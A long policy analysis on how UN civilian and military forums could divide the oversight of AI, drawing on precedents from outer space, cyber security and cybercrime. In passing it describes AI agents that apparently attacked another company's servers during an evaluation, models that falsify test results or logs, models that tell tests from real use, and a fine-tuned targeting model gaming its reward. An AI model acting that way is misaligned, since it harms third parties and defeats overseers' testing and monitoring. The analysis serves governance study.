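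The UN's scientific panel could study the attack for its 2027 report because OpenAI, which operated the agents, is a company. If a ministry had operated them, the Panel would have had to treat them as military AI, even though the victim was a civilian business. Some members might have argued that they could still describe the damage, but the wording of their mandate would have made even that risky.

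A civilian frontier agency might have had a partial role. If the ministry had used a commercial model and the agency applied the builder test of "civilian", it would still have supervised the developer. It could then have ordered new tests of the model if someone had told it about the attack. The agency would have had no jurisdiction if it applied the use test or if the ministry had trained the model itself.

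The UN Security Council could have taken up the case without classifying the model first. But it would have had to rely on what governments chose to tell it, and the ministry's government might have held a veto.

There would also have been a danger of mistaking an accident for an attack, which hardly arose in the real case. If the company had been in another country, that country's government would have seen an intrusion from a foreign defence ministry's computers and might reasonably have thought it deliberate. The ministry could have explained what happened, but a government that had attacked on purpose would probably give the same explanation. This is one use for the alert channel that the United States and China discussed in September 2026.

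No international body had a right to enter OpenAI either. The company chose to let the investigators in, and it published its own report on the same day as theirs. The gap is therefore partly the same for companies and armies, but it would be much easier to close for companies. Governments could require a company to report such an incident, as the EU's AI Act already does for the most capable models, and to admit a civilian agency's inspectors. METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data to find out why the agents misbehaved. Few defence ministries would agree to give the same access to a system they use for cyber operations.

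### How far checks during training would protect armies

Supporters of a purely civilian agency have a good answer to much of this. They argue that the military exclusion does little harm because the agency can do its work before the exclusion applies. Misalignment arises mostly in training, and the United Nations panel noted that companies in the United States and China develop almost all leading general-purpose models. An army that buys such a model inherits its faults, so an agency that finds a fault before release protects the army along with everyone else, and its inspectors never have to enter a military building.

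Accascina similarly argues that the UN should shift its attention to what he calls the "supply side", the places where companies produce, test and release frontier models. He notes that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that countries have no shared system for reporting incidents across borders. He proposes a small UN evaluation unit, built partly from the UN's existing computing centre. Developers would extend their existing voluntary testing agreements with British and American institutes to this unit. Accascina is concerned with countries that have no such institute rather than with armies, but the unit's test reports would be useful to both.

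The argument is convincing for faults already present in a commercial model at release. If a model falsifies its results in a company's tests, any army considering it should want to know. The protection weakens the more the army's system differs from the one the agency tested.

Later fine-tuning is one such departure. Because it is a form of training, a contractor could introduce a new fault by rewarding the wrong thing. For example, a targeting model rewarded for the number of targets that analysts accept might learn to write persuasive descriptions of doubtful targets. The tuned version may also have abilities that the agency never tested. Simmons-Edler and colleagues add that performance can drift after deployment. Operators may be unable to detect this drift in models that advise commanders.

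Armies may also have legitimate reasons to want versions with fewer safeguards. A model that refuses to discuss explosives is of limited use to a bomb-disposal unit, and removing that refusal does not make the model misaligned. Removing the developer's monitoring software without an equivalent replacement matters more, because monitoring is how operators find out that a model is misbehaving. The agency would have the least influence over models with published weights because, as Bengio and colleagues note, users can run them where nobody is monitoring.

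A careful ministry would test the adapted system, perhaps more thoroughly than any company would. But if the results were classified, the agency and other users of the original model would not learn about any fault their systems shared with the military one. The agency's own results might not predict how the military system behaves either, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The UN's scientific panel concluded that evaluators need to examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, surroundings and users. It also found that tests of single agents cannot detect the new risks that arise when many agents interact. An agency that had tested OpenAI's agents one at a time might well have approved them before July.

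The Hugging Face attack took place during an evaluation, which is a problem for anyone who relies on testing as the safeguard. The nearest military equivalent would be a ministry's secret cyber test, and a civilian agency would have no say in how the ministry isolated that test.

If the state trains the model itself, the agency's check disappears. This problem is limited while companies build nearly all leading models, but it would grow if governments moved more projects into defence ministries for secrecy or to avoid civilian licensing.

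A civilian agency would therefore catch many faults in AI models before armies bought them. It would be most effective with a commercial model that an army uses largely unchanged for a limited task, and least effective with large groups of adapted agents on a classified network. Armies seem likely to want these agents because they would probably save the most staff time.

### Whether existing testing and command duties are enough

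Sceptics doubt that the gap needs a new forum. Some of the experts whose views Bengio and colleagues describe think that severe loss of control is implausible. Others could accept the risk and still argue that armies already have the means to deal with it. Armies test their equipment, isolate sensitive networks and hold commanders responsible for what happens under their command, and they have good reason to avoid systems that ignore orders. In the CCW talks, some governments made a similar argument about autonomous weapons, saying that existing law was sufficient and that the group should concentrate on clarifying how it applies.

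This position is serious because an army has stronger reasons than most companies to insist on obedience, and it has long experience with equipment that can kill its own operators. A new forum could also take years to set up and then receive no useful information, because governments would keep their incidents secret.

But OpenAI also wanted obedient agents. It had tried to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and hundreds of them still attacked another company. Military testing may not be much better prepared for such behaviour. According to Simmons-Edler and colleagues, certification procedures are carried over from conventional systems and offer few measures or standards specific to AI, and armed forces around the world have worried that they lack expertise. A commander can take responsibility for a system only if someone has found out how it behaves. Existing duties are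 probably adequate for a weapon with a narrow task that engineers have tested in realistic conditions, but they are less convincing for general-purpose agents with network access.

Command duties also apply within one state's armed forces. An officer who discovers that a commercial model falsifies its logs has to tell superiors, who may repair the army's copy and classify the finding. Those duties do not require anyone to warn a hospital that uses the same model.

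## How outer space was split between two UN bodies

Governments have divided space issues between civilian and military forums for more than 60 years. As with AI, civilians and militaries often use the same equipment. The rocket that put Sputnik into orbit in 1957 was a modified Soviet missile, and Ukraine's forces now depend on Starlink, a commercial satellite internet service run by the US company SpaceX. The UN assigned the peaceful uses of space to one body and the arms race in space to another, much as the General Assembly later did with AI.

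### How the two bodies got their mandates

Diplomats first treated space as a disarmament problem. In March 1958 the Soviet Union offered to ban military uses of space if the United States also gave up its foreign military bases, a condition the United States would not accept. That December the General Assembly set the military question aside and created an ad hoc Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS). The Soviet Union boycotted it because Western and Western-aligned governments held most of the 18 seats. In 1959 the Assembly enlarged the committee and made it permanent, and in 1962 its members agreed to work by consensus so that neither bloc could outvote the other.

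The arms race in space got a multilateral forum much later. In 1981 the Assembly asked the disarmament committee in Geneva, since renamed the Conference on Disarmament, to take up the subject, and it has been on the agenda since 1982. In late 2025, according to the UN, the Assembly repeated that the Conference has "the primary role" in negotiating any agreement on the subject.

| | COPUOS | Conference on Disarmament |
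|---|---|---|
| Seat | Vienna | Geneva |
| Subject | Peaceful uses of outer space | Disarmament in general, with the arms race in space as one agenda item |
| Members | 110 states, plus 62 permanent observers | 65 states |
| Decisions | Consensus | Consensus |
| Assembly committee that deals with its work | Fourth Committee | First Committee |

COPUOS admits new members fairly easily. Six states joined in 2026 and four more applied (Martinez, 2026, *COPUOS at a turning point*). The Conference on Disarmament is much harder to enter. Its annual report lists 28 states that have asked for membership since 1982 and are still not members (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). In 2025, 32 states asked to take part in the year's work as non-members, and the Conference could agree on only 16 of them.

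### Arms control in a civilian treaty

Much of the negotiation of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty took place in the legal subcommittee of COPUOS, yet Article IV is an arms-control provision. It bans states from putting nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It also reserves the Moon and other celestial bodies for exclusively peaceful purposes and bans military bases, weapons tests and military manoeuvres there. It does not mention conventional weapons in orbit or ground-launched anti-satellite missiles.

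A civilian committee could write such an article because the two superpowers had already settled the main point. In 1963 both said they did not intend to station weapons of mass destruction in space, and the Assembly welcomed this in a resolution. Neither had to dismantle anything it had deployed. The negotiators also left "peaceful" undefined, and both countries went on launching spy satellites. The United States took the word to mean "non-aggressive", which allowed such satellites, while Soviet lawyers had at first taken it to mean "non-military".

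Governments have since argued about Article IV mostly in the UN's military forums. In 2024 the First Committee sent the Assembly a resolution affirming the ban on weapons of mass destruction in orbit. It passed by 167 votes to 4, with Russia among the opponents, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*. But COPUOS still has some role in the subject. Its June 2026 agenda included "ways and means of maintaining outer space for peaceful purposes", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*.

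### Debris from anti-satellite tests

Objects in low orbit travel at more than seven kilometres a second, so even a small fragment can wreck a satellite. When a military destroys a satellite, the debris creates a safety problem for every other user of low orbit, so both UN bodies have some claim to the subject.

On 11 January 2007, China fired a missile at Fengyun-1C, one of its old weather satellites, about 860 kilometres up. The collision produced more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track from the ground, many of which will stay in orbit for decades. WFUNA, a federation of UN associations, cites a US Space Force radar analyst who ranked anti-satellite tests first and third among the events that have produced the most debris.

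COPUOS was about to finish a set of debris guidelines when China carried out the test. Its technical subcommittee adopted them in February, and the full committee endorsed them in June, with China joining the consensus. Most of the seven guidelines concern ordinary operations, such as emptying the tanks of old rocket stages so they do not explode. Under the fourth, states should avoid intentionally destroying spacecraft if this would leave long-lived debris. A state that considers a break-up necessary should carry it out low enough for the fragments to fall out of orbit fairly soon.

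Militaries are the most likely to destroy a satellite on purpose, but the guidelines address such destruction through its effect on other users, without using the word "weapon". COPUOS could go no further than this. The guidelines are voluntary, and the committee had no mandate to decide whether states should have anti-satellite missiles.

The Conference on Disarmament could discuss the missile as a weapon. In February 2008, China and Russia submitted a draft treaty to the Conference that would ban placing weapons in space and using force against space objects. The draft would not have stopped a repeat of China's test, since it did not prohibit a state from testing a ground-launched missile on its own satellite. The United States opposed the draft, and the Conference has never begun negotiations on it.

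On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed Cosmos 1408, a defunct Soviet satellite, about 480 kilometres up. The test produced more than 1,500 trackable fragments, and the crew of the International Space Station, including two Russian cosmonauts, had to shelter in their capsules. Delegates in COPUOS could cite the fourth guideline, but it doesn't specify a safe altitude, so Russia could argue that its test was low enough. The Conference in Geneva had not negotiated a treaty on any subject since the 1990s.

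Governments eventually dealt with these tests outside both bodies. In April 2022 the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly straight up at their target. That December the General Assembly adopted resolution 77/41, a First Committee draft that called on all states to make the same commitment. The vote was 155 to 9 with 9 abstentions, and China and Russia voted against. By August 2026, 38 states had made the pledge, including all EU members, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns of rising threats in space*. China, Russia and India, the other countries that have carried out such tests, had not.

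The pledge concerns an act that other countries can detect, and it doesn't require a definition of a space weapon, but it is narrow. In late October 2026, China tested another weapon that it had launched into orbit several months earlier, according to Mint's *Is the orbit next battlefield?*. Even if China had made the pledge, it would not have covered this test, because the weapon was already in orbit. The fourth guideline hardly applies either, since the test left no debris field that could endanger other spacecraft, according to Reuters sources cited in CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*.

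### What each body has produced

COPUOS has a respectable record. Between 1967 and 1979, governments used it to complete five space treaties, covering general principles, the rescue of astronauts, liability for damage, registration of space objects and the Moon. Few states joined the Moon treaty. The committee then turned to voluntary texts, including the debris guidelines and, in 2019, 21 guidelines on keeping space usable in the long term. Martinez describes two of the 21 on traffic in orbit. In one, states agree to share contact details for satellite operators and information about objects in orbit. In the other, operators check for possible collisions throughout a satellite's controlled flight.

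The Conference on Disarmament has produced no agreement on space. From 1985 to 1994 it had a committee on space that could examine proposals but not negotiate on them. The last treaty negotiated in the Conference, on nuclear tests, dates from 1996. The Conference decides procedure as well as substance by consensus, so one member can prevent work from starting. In 2013 its president, Iran's ambassador, proposed a simplified programme of work. Dalbert reported in *No action on CD/1952* that no delegation formally opposed the proposal, but the president chose not to seek a decision because some members had not accepted it.

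In 2025 the Conference held seven informal meetings on space. Delegates discussed "areas of possible convergence", and the coordinator consulted them about a draft report. The 2026 agenda includes the item again with the same wording.

### Protecting civilian work or postponing the hard part

The record seems at first to justify the split. COPUOS members wrote rules on rescue and liability without waiting for an agreement on weapons. They also negotiated the 21 guidelines through most of the 2010s, continuing even after Russia's annexation of Crimea badly damaged its relations with the West. In a combined forum, governments could have held back the guidelines to win concessions on other issues. Something like this happened in the Conference, where for several years China would agree to talks on fissile material for nuclear weapons only if members also negotiated on space.

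The timing makes this less conclusive. COPUOS completed its treaties in the 1960s and 1970s, when disarmament negotiators in Geneva also agreed treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons. Neither forum has produced a new space treaty since 1979. Relations between the superpowers probably explain more of the early success than the division of labour does.

The split has not kept politics out of the civilian committee either. In June 2026 COPUOS failed to adopt its own report, which left it without an agreed agenda for 2027. One dispute was over the term "developing countries", which the United States had rejected in February and which China and others wanted to keep. Martinez blames tension between the major space powers, the growth in membership and the UN's shortage of cash. He nonetheless wants COPUOS to keep deciding by consensus. *Is COPUOS at a turning point?* (Jenet, Schuman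 and colleagues, 2026) describes a committee from the start of the space age that is struggling to keep pace with a changed environment.

The main argument against the split concerns the rules that governments have postponed. In Xinhua's *U.S. faces global criticism after deploying weapons in space* (2026), Lemmy Nyongesa Mulaku, a scholar of international affairs at the University of Nairobi, noted that the 1967 treaty still does not ban conventional weapons in space or ground-based weapons against satellites. COPUOS had no mandate to close that gap, and the Conference, which had one, could not use it. Carlos Foradori, an Argentine ambassador who coordinated the Conference's space meetings in 2025, objects to discussing safety and security separately. Arab News' *Security and sustainability in space must go hand in hand* (2026) quotes him as saying that "everything built for sustainability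 can be undone by a single hostile act". He added that the specialists on each side are very often talking about the same satellites.

The division itself can hardly be blamed for all of this, because the Conference is also deadlocked on nuclear disarmament, where no civilian body shares the work. The more avoidable mistake was to keep sending military space issues to a forum where any member could block them. Every year that the Assembly reaffirms the Conference's primary role, governments can say that a forum is responsible for the subject, even though nobody is negotiating there. The 2025 resolution reaffirming that role passed by 177 votes to 2.

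### Joint meetings and working groups

Since 2015 the First and Fourth Committees have occasionally met jointly to discuss "possible challenges to space security and sustainability". The UN's deputy disarmament chief and the head of its space office both took part in the 2017 meeting, according to the United Nations' *First Committee 11th meeting* (2017). In 2022 the First Committee's chair called the joint meeting an "integrated forum", according to a United Nations summary. These meetings are panel discussions, and each committee adopts its own resolutions afterwards. In 2024 a First Committee speaker was still asking for regular dialogue with the Fourth, according to the United Nations.

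Experts have done better when they coordinated the documents themselves. In 2013 a group of government experts on the security side agreed on a report about transparency and confidence-building in space. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Statement to the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), that report and the 2019 COPUOS guidelines complement each other because people on both sides deliberately aligned them. Martinez, who delivered the statement, had chaired the COPUOS group that drafted the guidelines, so he was not a neutral judge. Still, states accepted both texts by consensus.

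The Assembly has also created working groups that, unlike the Conference, are open to any UN member. The first met in 2022 and 2023 and focused on how states behave in space. At its third session, delegates discussed possible norms and how these might contribute to a binding treaty, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Open-Ended Working Group on Reducing Space Threats*. The group ended without an agreed report. In 2024 a smaller group of government experts reached consensus on possible elements of a binding instrument, the South China Morning Post reported.

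By then the Assembly had approved two further open working groups, one for each approach. Western governments mostly preferred norms of behaviour, which they could agree on quickly, while Russia and China wanted a treaty against weapons in space. To avoid rival talks, the Assembly merged the two groups into one for 2024 to 2028. UNODA's *Open-ended working group on the prevention of an arms race* gives the merged group's task as recommending ways to prevent an arms race in space "in all its aspects", with two five-day sessions a year from 2025. Foradori chairs the group.

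Project Ploughshares' *Open in Name Only* (2025) reports that the group's first session, in April 2025, stalled over procedure. The Canadian researcher Jessica West and her co-author saw only cautious progress in July, with key threats left undiscussed and civil society's participation limited. A year later, at the third session, delegates discussed protecting satellites that provide civilian and humanitarian services.

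The fourth and latest session took place in Geneva in November 2026. In September, the US Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, had acknowledged for the first time that the United States has weapons in orbit. On 24 November, Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemned this in a joint statement, according to Tehran Times' *Iran, China, Russia, Belarus and Cuba condemn any move to weaponize*. They called for a binding and verifiable treaty and said confidence-building measures could not replace one. China had tested its own orbital weapon about a month earlier, but the test became public only in December.

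Foradori considers it an accomplishment that Russia, the United States, China and India are all talking in the same room. He is probably right that this looks good compared with the Conference's record. But the group can only make recommendations, and it has four sessions left.

### What carries over to AI

COPUOS's treatment of debris is the most useful precedent. Like the aviation treaty's ban on attacking airliners, the fourth guideline applies to armies because they might harm others, regardless of what weapons they own. An AI agency could similarly tell states not to release AI agents onto the open internet. Russian cosmonauts had to shelter from debris created by their country's test, and an army that lost control of its agents might also damage networks it uses.

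Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty also requires governments to authorise and continually supervise private space activities, and makes them internationally responsible for those activities as well as their own. An AI treaty with such a clause could identify the responsible state without first classifying the model. The clause might not settle every dispute, though. In October 2026 China's disarmament ambassador, Li Chijiang, called for study of the legal disputes that arise when commercial space firms become involved in other countries' wars, Xinhua reported. Companies that sell AI models to foreign armies raise much the same issue.

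The autonomous weapons talks could stall as the Conference on Disarmament did, since the CCW also works by consensus and some of its members resist moving the subject elsewhere. The comparison is a little unfair, because CCW delegates have at least agreed on a text. But if the talks do stall, repeated praise in Assembly resolutions would not help much.

The main difference is what outsiders can see. A satellite launch is hard to hide, and several countries have the radars and telescopes to follow satellites in orbit. Mint, citing tracking data, put the number of active satellites at 16,920 in December 2026. Other governments could count the fragments from China's 2007 test and Russia's 2021 test and identify the satellites they came from without help from either country.

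Observation has limits even in space. In October 2026 a Russian military satellite approached a commercial one belonging to ICEYE US. Analysts who saw the manoeuvre could say only that it might have been a rehearsal for an attack. Meink did not disclose what kind of weapons the United States had put in orbit. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell, who catalogues launches, inferred that they were probably jammers, and he knew of several US satellites with secret payloads. Western intelligence services reportedly believe that Russia plans to launch a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon, which Article IV would prohibit. The treaty does not provide for pre-launch inspections.

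Outsiders usually lack even this much with AI models, above all on classified networks. Satellites also keep the same identity throughout their lives, and states are supposed to register them with the UN. The Secure World Foundation suggests that governments use the register to mark satellites that provide critical civilian and humanitarian services, to help protect them in wartime. Labeling an AI model this way would do little good if a hospital and an army were running identical copies.

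A moratorium like the one on anti-satellite missile tests therefore works best for AI conduct that leaves traces outside the organisation responsible. An attack on another company's servers may leave such traces, although investigators needed OpenAI's internal records to explain the July attack. If armies promised not to use general-purpose models to select targets, other governments would mostly have to trust them.

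## How cyber security and cybercrime were split at the UN

UN members divide cyber issues mainly by the attacker's identity and motive, even though the victim of a network break-in often does not know who is behind it. The General Assembly's First Committee, which handles international security, discusses what states do to one another online. Its Third Committee, which handles human rights and crime prevention, deals with people who break the law online, usually for money.

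Cyber security and cybercrime began as one subject at the UN. In 1998 Russia brought a resolution on information security to the First Committee, and its preamble also called for preventing criminal misuse (Hakmeh and Vignard, *ICTs, International Security, and Cybercrime*, 2021). Crime specialists later took up cybercrime separately, many of them in Vienna, where the UN Office on Drugs and Crime is based.

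### From expert groups to a permanent forum

Starting in 2004, the Assembly set up six groups of governmental experts on cyber security. Each had 15 to 25 member states and met behind closed doors, according to SIPRI. Two of the six failed to agree on a report. The third group agreed in 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and the fourth recommended 11 voluntary norms in 2015, which all UN members then agreed to follow.

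Two working groups open to every UN member met, the first from 2019 to 2021 and the second from 2021 to 2025. In July 2025 the second group agreed by consensus on a successor, called the Global Mechanism, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, described as the UN's first permanent mechanism on the subject. It works in five-year cycles, with yearly plenaries for four years and a review conference in the fifth. It held an organisational session in March 2026 and its first substantive plenary in New York from 20 to 24 July. UNODA scheduled the first meetings of its two thematic groups, one on specific threats and one on helping states build expertise, for 7 to 11 December.

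The Mechanism decides by consensus, and delegates still have many of their old disagreements. In July the Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), while other governments think states should first carry out the norms they already have. Delegates also argued about who should appoint the people running the thematic groups, but they adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027.

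Any state can keep a company or research group out of the plenary without giving a reason. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that states blocked 50 of the first 92 applicants, many of them organisations that run networks or study attacks. A forum on military AI with the same rule could easily end up without the developers who know most about the models.

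### A crime treaty with three ratifications

Many countries already had a cybercrime treaty, the Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001, which had 82 parties by June 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Russia never joined it and wanted a UN treaty instead. In December 2019 the Assembly voted by 79 to 60 to start negotiating one, over the opposition of the United States and the European Union. Five years later the Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime by consensus. Sixty-five states signed it in Hanoi on 25 October 2025, according to Global Issues' *Sixty-five nations sign first UN treaty to fight cybercrime* (2025).

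Parties to the convention must criminalize acts such as hacking and online fraud under their own law and help one another collect electronic evidence. The convention does not set rules for a government's own cyber operations.

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that 96 countries had signed the treaty by 4 December 2026, including Australia, Britain and Canada but not the United States. Only three had ratified it, and it needs 40 ratifications. After the Hanoi ceremony, the research network Global Initiative had expected it to reach that number fairly soon.

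The three parties, Qatar, Azerbaijan and Vietnam, all rejected the clause that would let another party take a dispute to the International Court of Justice, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*. If later parties do the same, there will be no equivalent of the MH17 appeal for cybercrime.

### Who did it, and why

Hakmeh and Vignard describe the rule for dividing cases between the two committees. A cyber operation that matters for international security is generally political, whether a state or a terrorist group carries it out. People usually presume that a cybercrime is the work of someone outside government, and most cybercrime does not affect relations between states.

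The rule works well enough in hindsight, but it is much less useful during an attack, when it may be impossible to identify the attacker or the motive. Criminals sometimes work for governments, and intelligence services sometimes pose as criminals. A government may also knowingly tolerate a gang on its territory as long as the victims are abroad.

Costa Rica faced all of these possibilities in 2022. In April a gang called Conti attacked the finance ministry with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and demanded $10 million. The ministry shut down its tax and customs systems, and importers went back to paper forms. The government refused to pay, and the attackers hit more public bodies. Rodrigo Chaves became president on 8 May and declared a national emergency the same day. At the end of the month a second gang, Hive, attacked the social security fund, which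 runs the public hospitals, and doctors lost access to patients' records.

The ransom demand suggested ordinary crime. But Conti had declared its support for the Russian government in February 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, and it now urged Costa Ricans to overthrow their own government. Chaves said the country was at war. Some security analysts thought the gang mostly wanted publicity while its members moved to other groups. In February 2023, ten months after the attack, British officials said that key members of the criminal network behind Conti very likely had links to Russian intelligence. Their statement did not establish that anyone in Moscow had ordered the attack.

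In April, the technicians had to isolate the infected machines and restore the data, and this work was much the same whoever was responsible. At the UN, however, the forum for discussing such an incident depended on who was responsible.

| Who was behind the attack | UN track | What Costa Rica could use in spring 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals acting alone | Crime | Requests for evidence under the Budapest Convention, but only to its parties |
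| A gang that Russia tolerated | Partly both | The same requests, and a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing such attacks from one's territory |
| A gang working for Russia | Security | The law on state responsibility and the voluntary norms, with no UN cyber body to investigate a complaint |

Neither track offered much practical help. The security working group had finished a session on 1 April and did not meet again until late July. It had no investigators, and states had not yet set up its directory of emergency contacts. Negotiations on the UN crime treaty had started only weeks earlier. Costa Rica could use the Budapest Convention to request evidence from fellow parties such as the United States, but not from Russia. Most of the help came directly from friendly governments, including the United States and Spain, and from companies such as Microsoft.

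Costa Rica and Russia have both signed the new UN cybercrime convention. If they ratify it and it enters into force, Costa Rica will be able to ask Russia for electronic evidence. Russia could still refuse on grounds of sovereignty or security, and its constitution forbids extraditing its own citizens. If the Russian state had been involved in the crime, it would be deciding whether to hand over evidence against itself.

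Some governments use a better rule at home. Hakmeh and Vignard cite a British framework that classifies an incident by its type, its target and the severity of its effects. Officials use the classification to decide which agency leads the response, and revise it as investigators learn more. An attack on hospitals would get an urgent response on the first day, even if no one yet knew whether it was crime or espionage. The UN has no equivalent, partly because its two committees write texts and do not respond to incidents.

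### How ransomware entered the security talks

The expert groups had long said that criminals could threaten international security, but they deliberately left cybercrime in general to other forums. That became harder once gangs began to shut down hospitals and fuel pipelines. UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026) lists the attack on Colonial Pipeline, which supplies much of the eastern United States with fuel, among the incidents that formed the background to the talks of 2021 to 2025.

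By July 2025 the working group's draft final report said that ransomware "may have an impact on international peace and security". The first dozen speakers wanted the report to mention it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Does Ransomware Have to Do with War and Peace* (2025). Other delegations replied that ransomware was a crime and belonged in the Third Committee. The final report kept the reference. A year later, South Korea proposed ransomware as a topic for one of the Global Mechanism's thematic groups, according to an unofficial transcript, the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*.

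Delegates brought ransomware into the security talks because of the damage it does to public services, without having settled who the gangs worked for. This is close to the British approach. The drawback is that the Mechanism and the crime convention now both cover ransomware.

One of the 11 norms, 13(d), links the two tracks. Under it, states should consider how best to exchange information, assist each other and "prosecute terrorist and criminal use" of these technologies. It gives security diplomats a reason to talk about police work, and crime negotiators could have built on it, but few seem to have done so. Hakmeh and Vignard found in 2021 that the norm had not systematically reinforced states' efforts in the Third Committee. They also found that the two committees had no structured, formal exchange and that many delegates in one did not know what the other was doing.

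Two other norms are more useful during an attack. Under 13(c), states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts online. Under 13(h), they should respond to appropriate requests for help when an attack hits another country's critical infrastructure. On 13(c), the 2021 expert group added that a victim should notify the state from which an attack seems to come, and that state should acknowledge the message. Neither the notice nor the reply implies that the notified state is responsible.

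This drafting is sensible because it lets two governments start cooperating before they agree on who is to blame. Under these norms, Costa Rica could have asked Russia, without accusing anyone in the Kremlin, to stop computers on Russian territory from being used in the attack. But Russia could have ignored the request, because the norms are voluntary.

### Two groups on the same subject

Rival sponsors created another overlap within the security track. In 2017 the fifth expert group ended without a report because its members disagreed about how international law, including the right of self-defence, applies to cyber operations. In 2018 Russia proposed an open working group and the United States proposed a sixth expert group. Each voted against the other's resolution, but the Assembly adopted both that December. As a result, from 2019 to 2021 a closed group of 25 states and an open group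 of all 193 UN members discussed the same threats, norms and law.

States knew that the two groups would duplicate each other's work. Russia could present its group as the more democratic one because every country had a seat. The United States and its allies wanted a smaller group that would build on the 2015 norms, which they accused Russia of rewording in its resolution.

The burden is hard to quantify, but it fell mostly on small delegations. According to Hakmeh and Vignard, many missions in New York were completely new to the subject when the working group began, and smaller ones can often follow only their government's priorities. Diplomats also spent time disputing what should come next. In autumn 2020, before either existing group had reported, the First Committee voted to create another working group to run until 2025. After two years of parallel meetings, the list of agreed norms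 still had 11 entries.

Even so, both groups reached consensus, the working group in March 2021 and the UN Group of Governmental Experts in May. Several things probably helped. The United States, Russia and China were members of both groups, so each could have retaliated if another had blocked the report it cared about. According to Digital Watch's *OEWG 2019-2021 final substantive report*, the working group mostly reaffirmed the earlier expert reports and the application of international law. Its chair put many of the disputed proposals into a separate summary that states did not have to approve. The expert group then called the two groups' work "complementary", and later that year Russia and the United States co-sponsored a resolution that welcomed both reports.

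The one benefit of the duplication was that the open group let every country discuss the 2015 norms before endorsing them again, while the smaller group worked out what they meant in practice. Before 2021 many governments knew little about the expert groups' reports, even though they had formally agreed to be guided by those norms. One group with two stages could have done the same for less money, but neither Russia nor the United States offered that in 2018.

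### Whether separate tracks helped

Defenders of the wider split between security and crime argue that it let work on one continue when the other stalled. The record partly supports them. After the security experts failed to agree in 2017, a separate group on cybercrime kept meeting and adopted 63 conclusions and recommendations in April 2021. Negotiators finished the crime treaty in 2024, although Russia was making no progress on its demand for a binding treaty on state conduct. In a single negotiation, Russia might have held back one text to get the other.

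More recently the positions have reversed. The security side has its permanent Mechanism, while the crime convention is 37 ratifications short. In January 2026 states also failed to agree on rules of procedure for the convention's future conference, mainly because of a dispute over the role of civil society, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*

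But the crime treaty may have advanced simply because Russia wanted it and Western governments decided they could limit its faults better by taking part in the negotiations. The argument is also based on the texts agreed, not on their results. Separate negotiations may well have made the norms and the convention easier to write, but they did nothing for a finance ministry that needed help before it knew whether its attacker was a state or a criminal group.

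### The same problems with AI models

If governments divide AI cases by user, they will depend on attribution in the same way. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's network and deletes its records. A military forum would be responsible if an army had sent the agent, and a civilian agency if a company or a criminal had, but the hospital would not know who had sent it. The agency could still take a report and warn other users of the same model before anyone had established who was to blame, much as the 2021 guidance on notification suggests.

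AI adds a difficulty that Costa Rica did not face, because an attack may have no person with a motive behind it. Nobody directed the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The UN convention makes unauthorised access an offence only if it is intentional, so prosecutors might have no crime to charge. A rule based on the actor and the purpose needs both, and such an attack may have neither in the usual sense.

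The events of 2018 also suggest that better scope clauses cannot prevent every overlap. A government looking for a friendlier forum can create one if it has the votes. Russia, which has opposed the Assembly's resolutions on military AI, could propose its own working group on the subject, and a majority might well accept both sides' proposals, as it did with cyber security. Drafters would then have to connect two mandates whose sponsors had meant them to compete.

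States may also bring part of AI under the crime track. They plan to meet in January 2027 to consider a protocol to the cybercrime convention. China has proposed making it a crime to intentionally spread false information with AI, and Russia's much longer list of proposals includes the criminal use of AI. Under China's proposals, firms that provide technical support could also be liable if they should have known that criminals were using their services. A prosecutor might try to apply that rule to the developer of a general-purpose model. Anjum and Abdalla point out that the convention is technology-neutral and can already cover a hacker who uses AI. The European Union, Britain, Norway and New Zealand want proof of a gap before they agree to new offences.

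For now, one person connects the security track with the UN's civilian AI work. The Global Mechanism's first chair also co-chairs the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. EU Cyber Direct sees a chance to link the two agendas but warns that they could run in parallel under the same chair. The two forums' mandates make the parallel outcome rather likely. Delegates to the Mechanism can discuss how an army uses an AI model to break into foreign networks, but the same chair would have to rule that subject out of order in the Dialogue.

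## Civilian agencies in weapons investigations

To find out why an army's AI system had attacked an ambulance, a military forum would need people who can test models and read their logs, and most of them work for companies or civilian institutes. Chemical weapons investigators have a similar problem, because most doctors who can tell whether a patient has inhaled nerve gas work for health services. In Syria in 2013, the UN solved this by borrowing specialists from two other organisations for a single inquiry. In Iraq after 1991, it divided the work between two permanent teams, with more friction.

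### An inquiry without its own inspectors

In 1987 the UN General Assembly authorised the secretary-general to investigate alleged chemical and biological attacks. According to UNODA's *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, any member state can report an attack, and the secretary-general can then send a team to establish the facts. Smidovich (2021), in *The Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use*, writes that before sending a team, the secretary-general reviews the evidence and decides whether it justifies one.

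The UN Secretary-General's Mechanism has no permanent inspectors. Governments nominate experts and laboratories for a roster, and UNODA helps train them. Courses in late 2025 covered transporting toxic samples and managing a biological crime scene, according to UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026).

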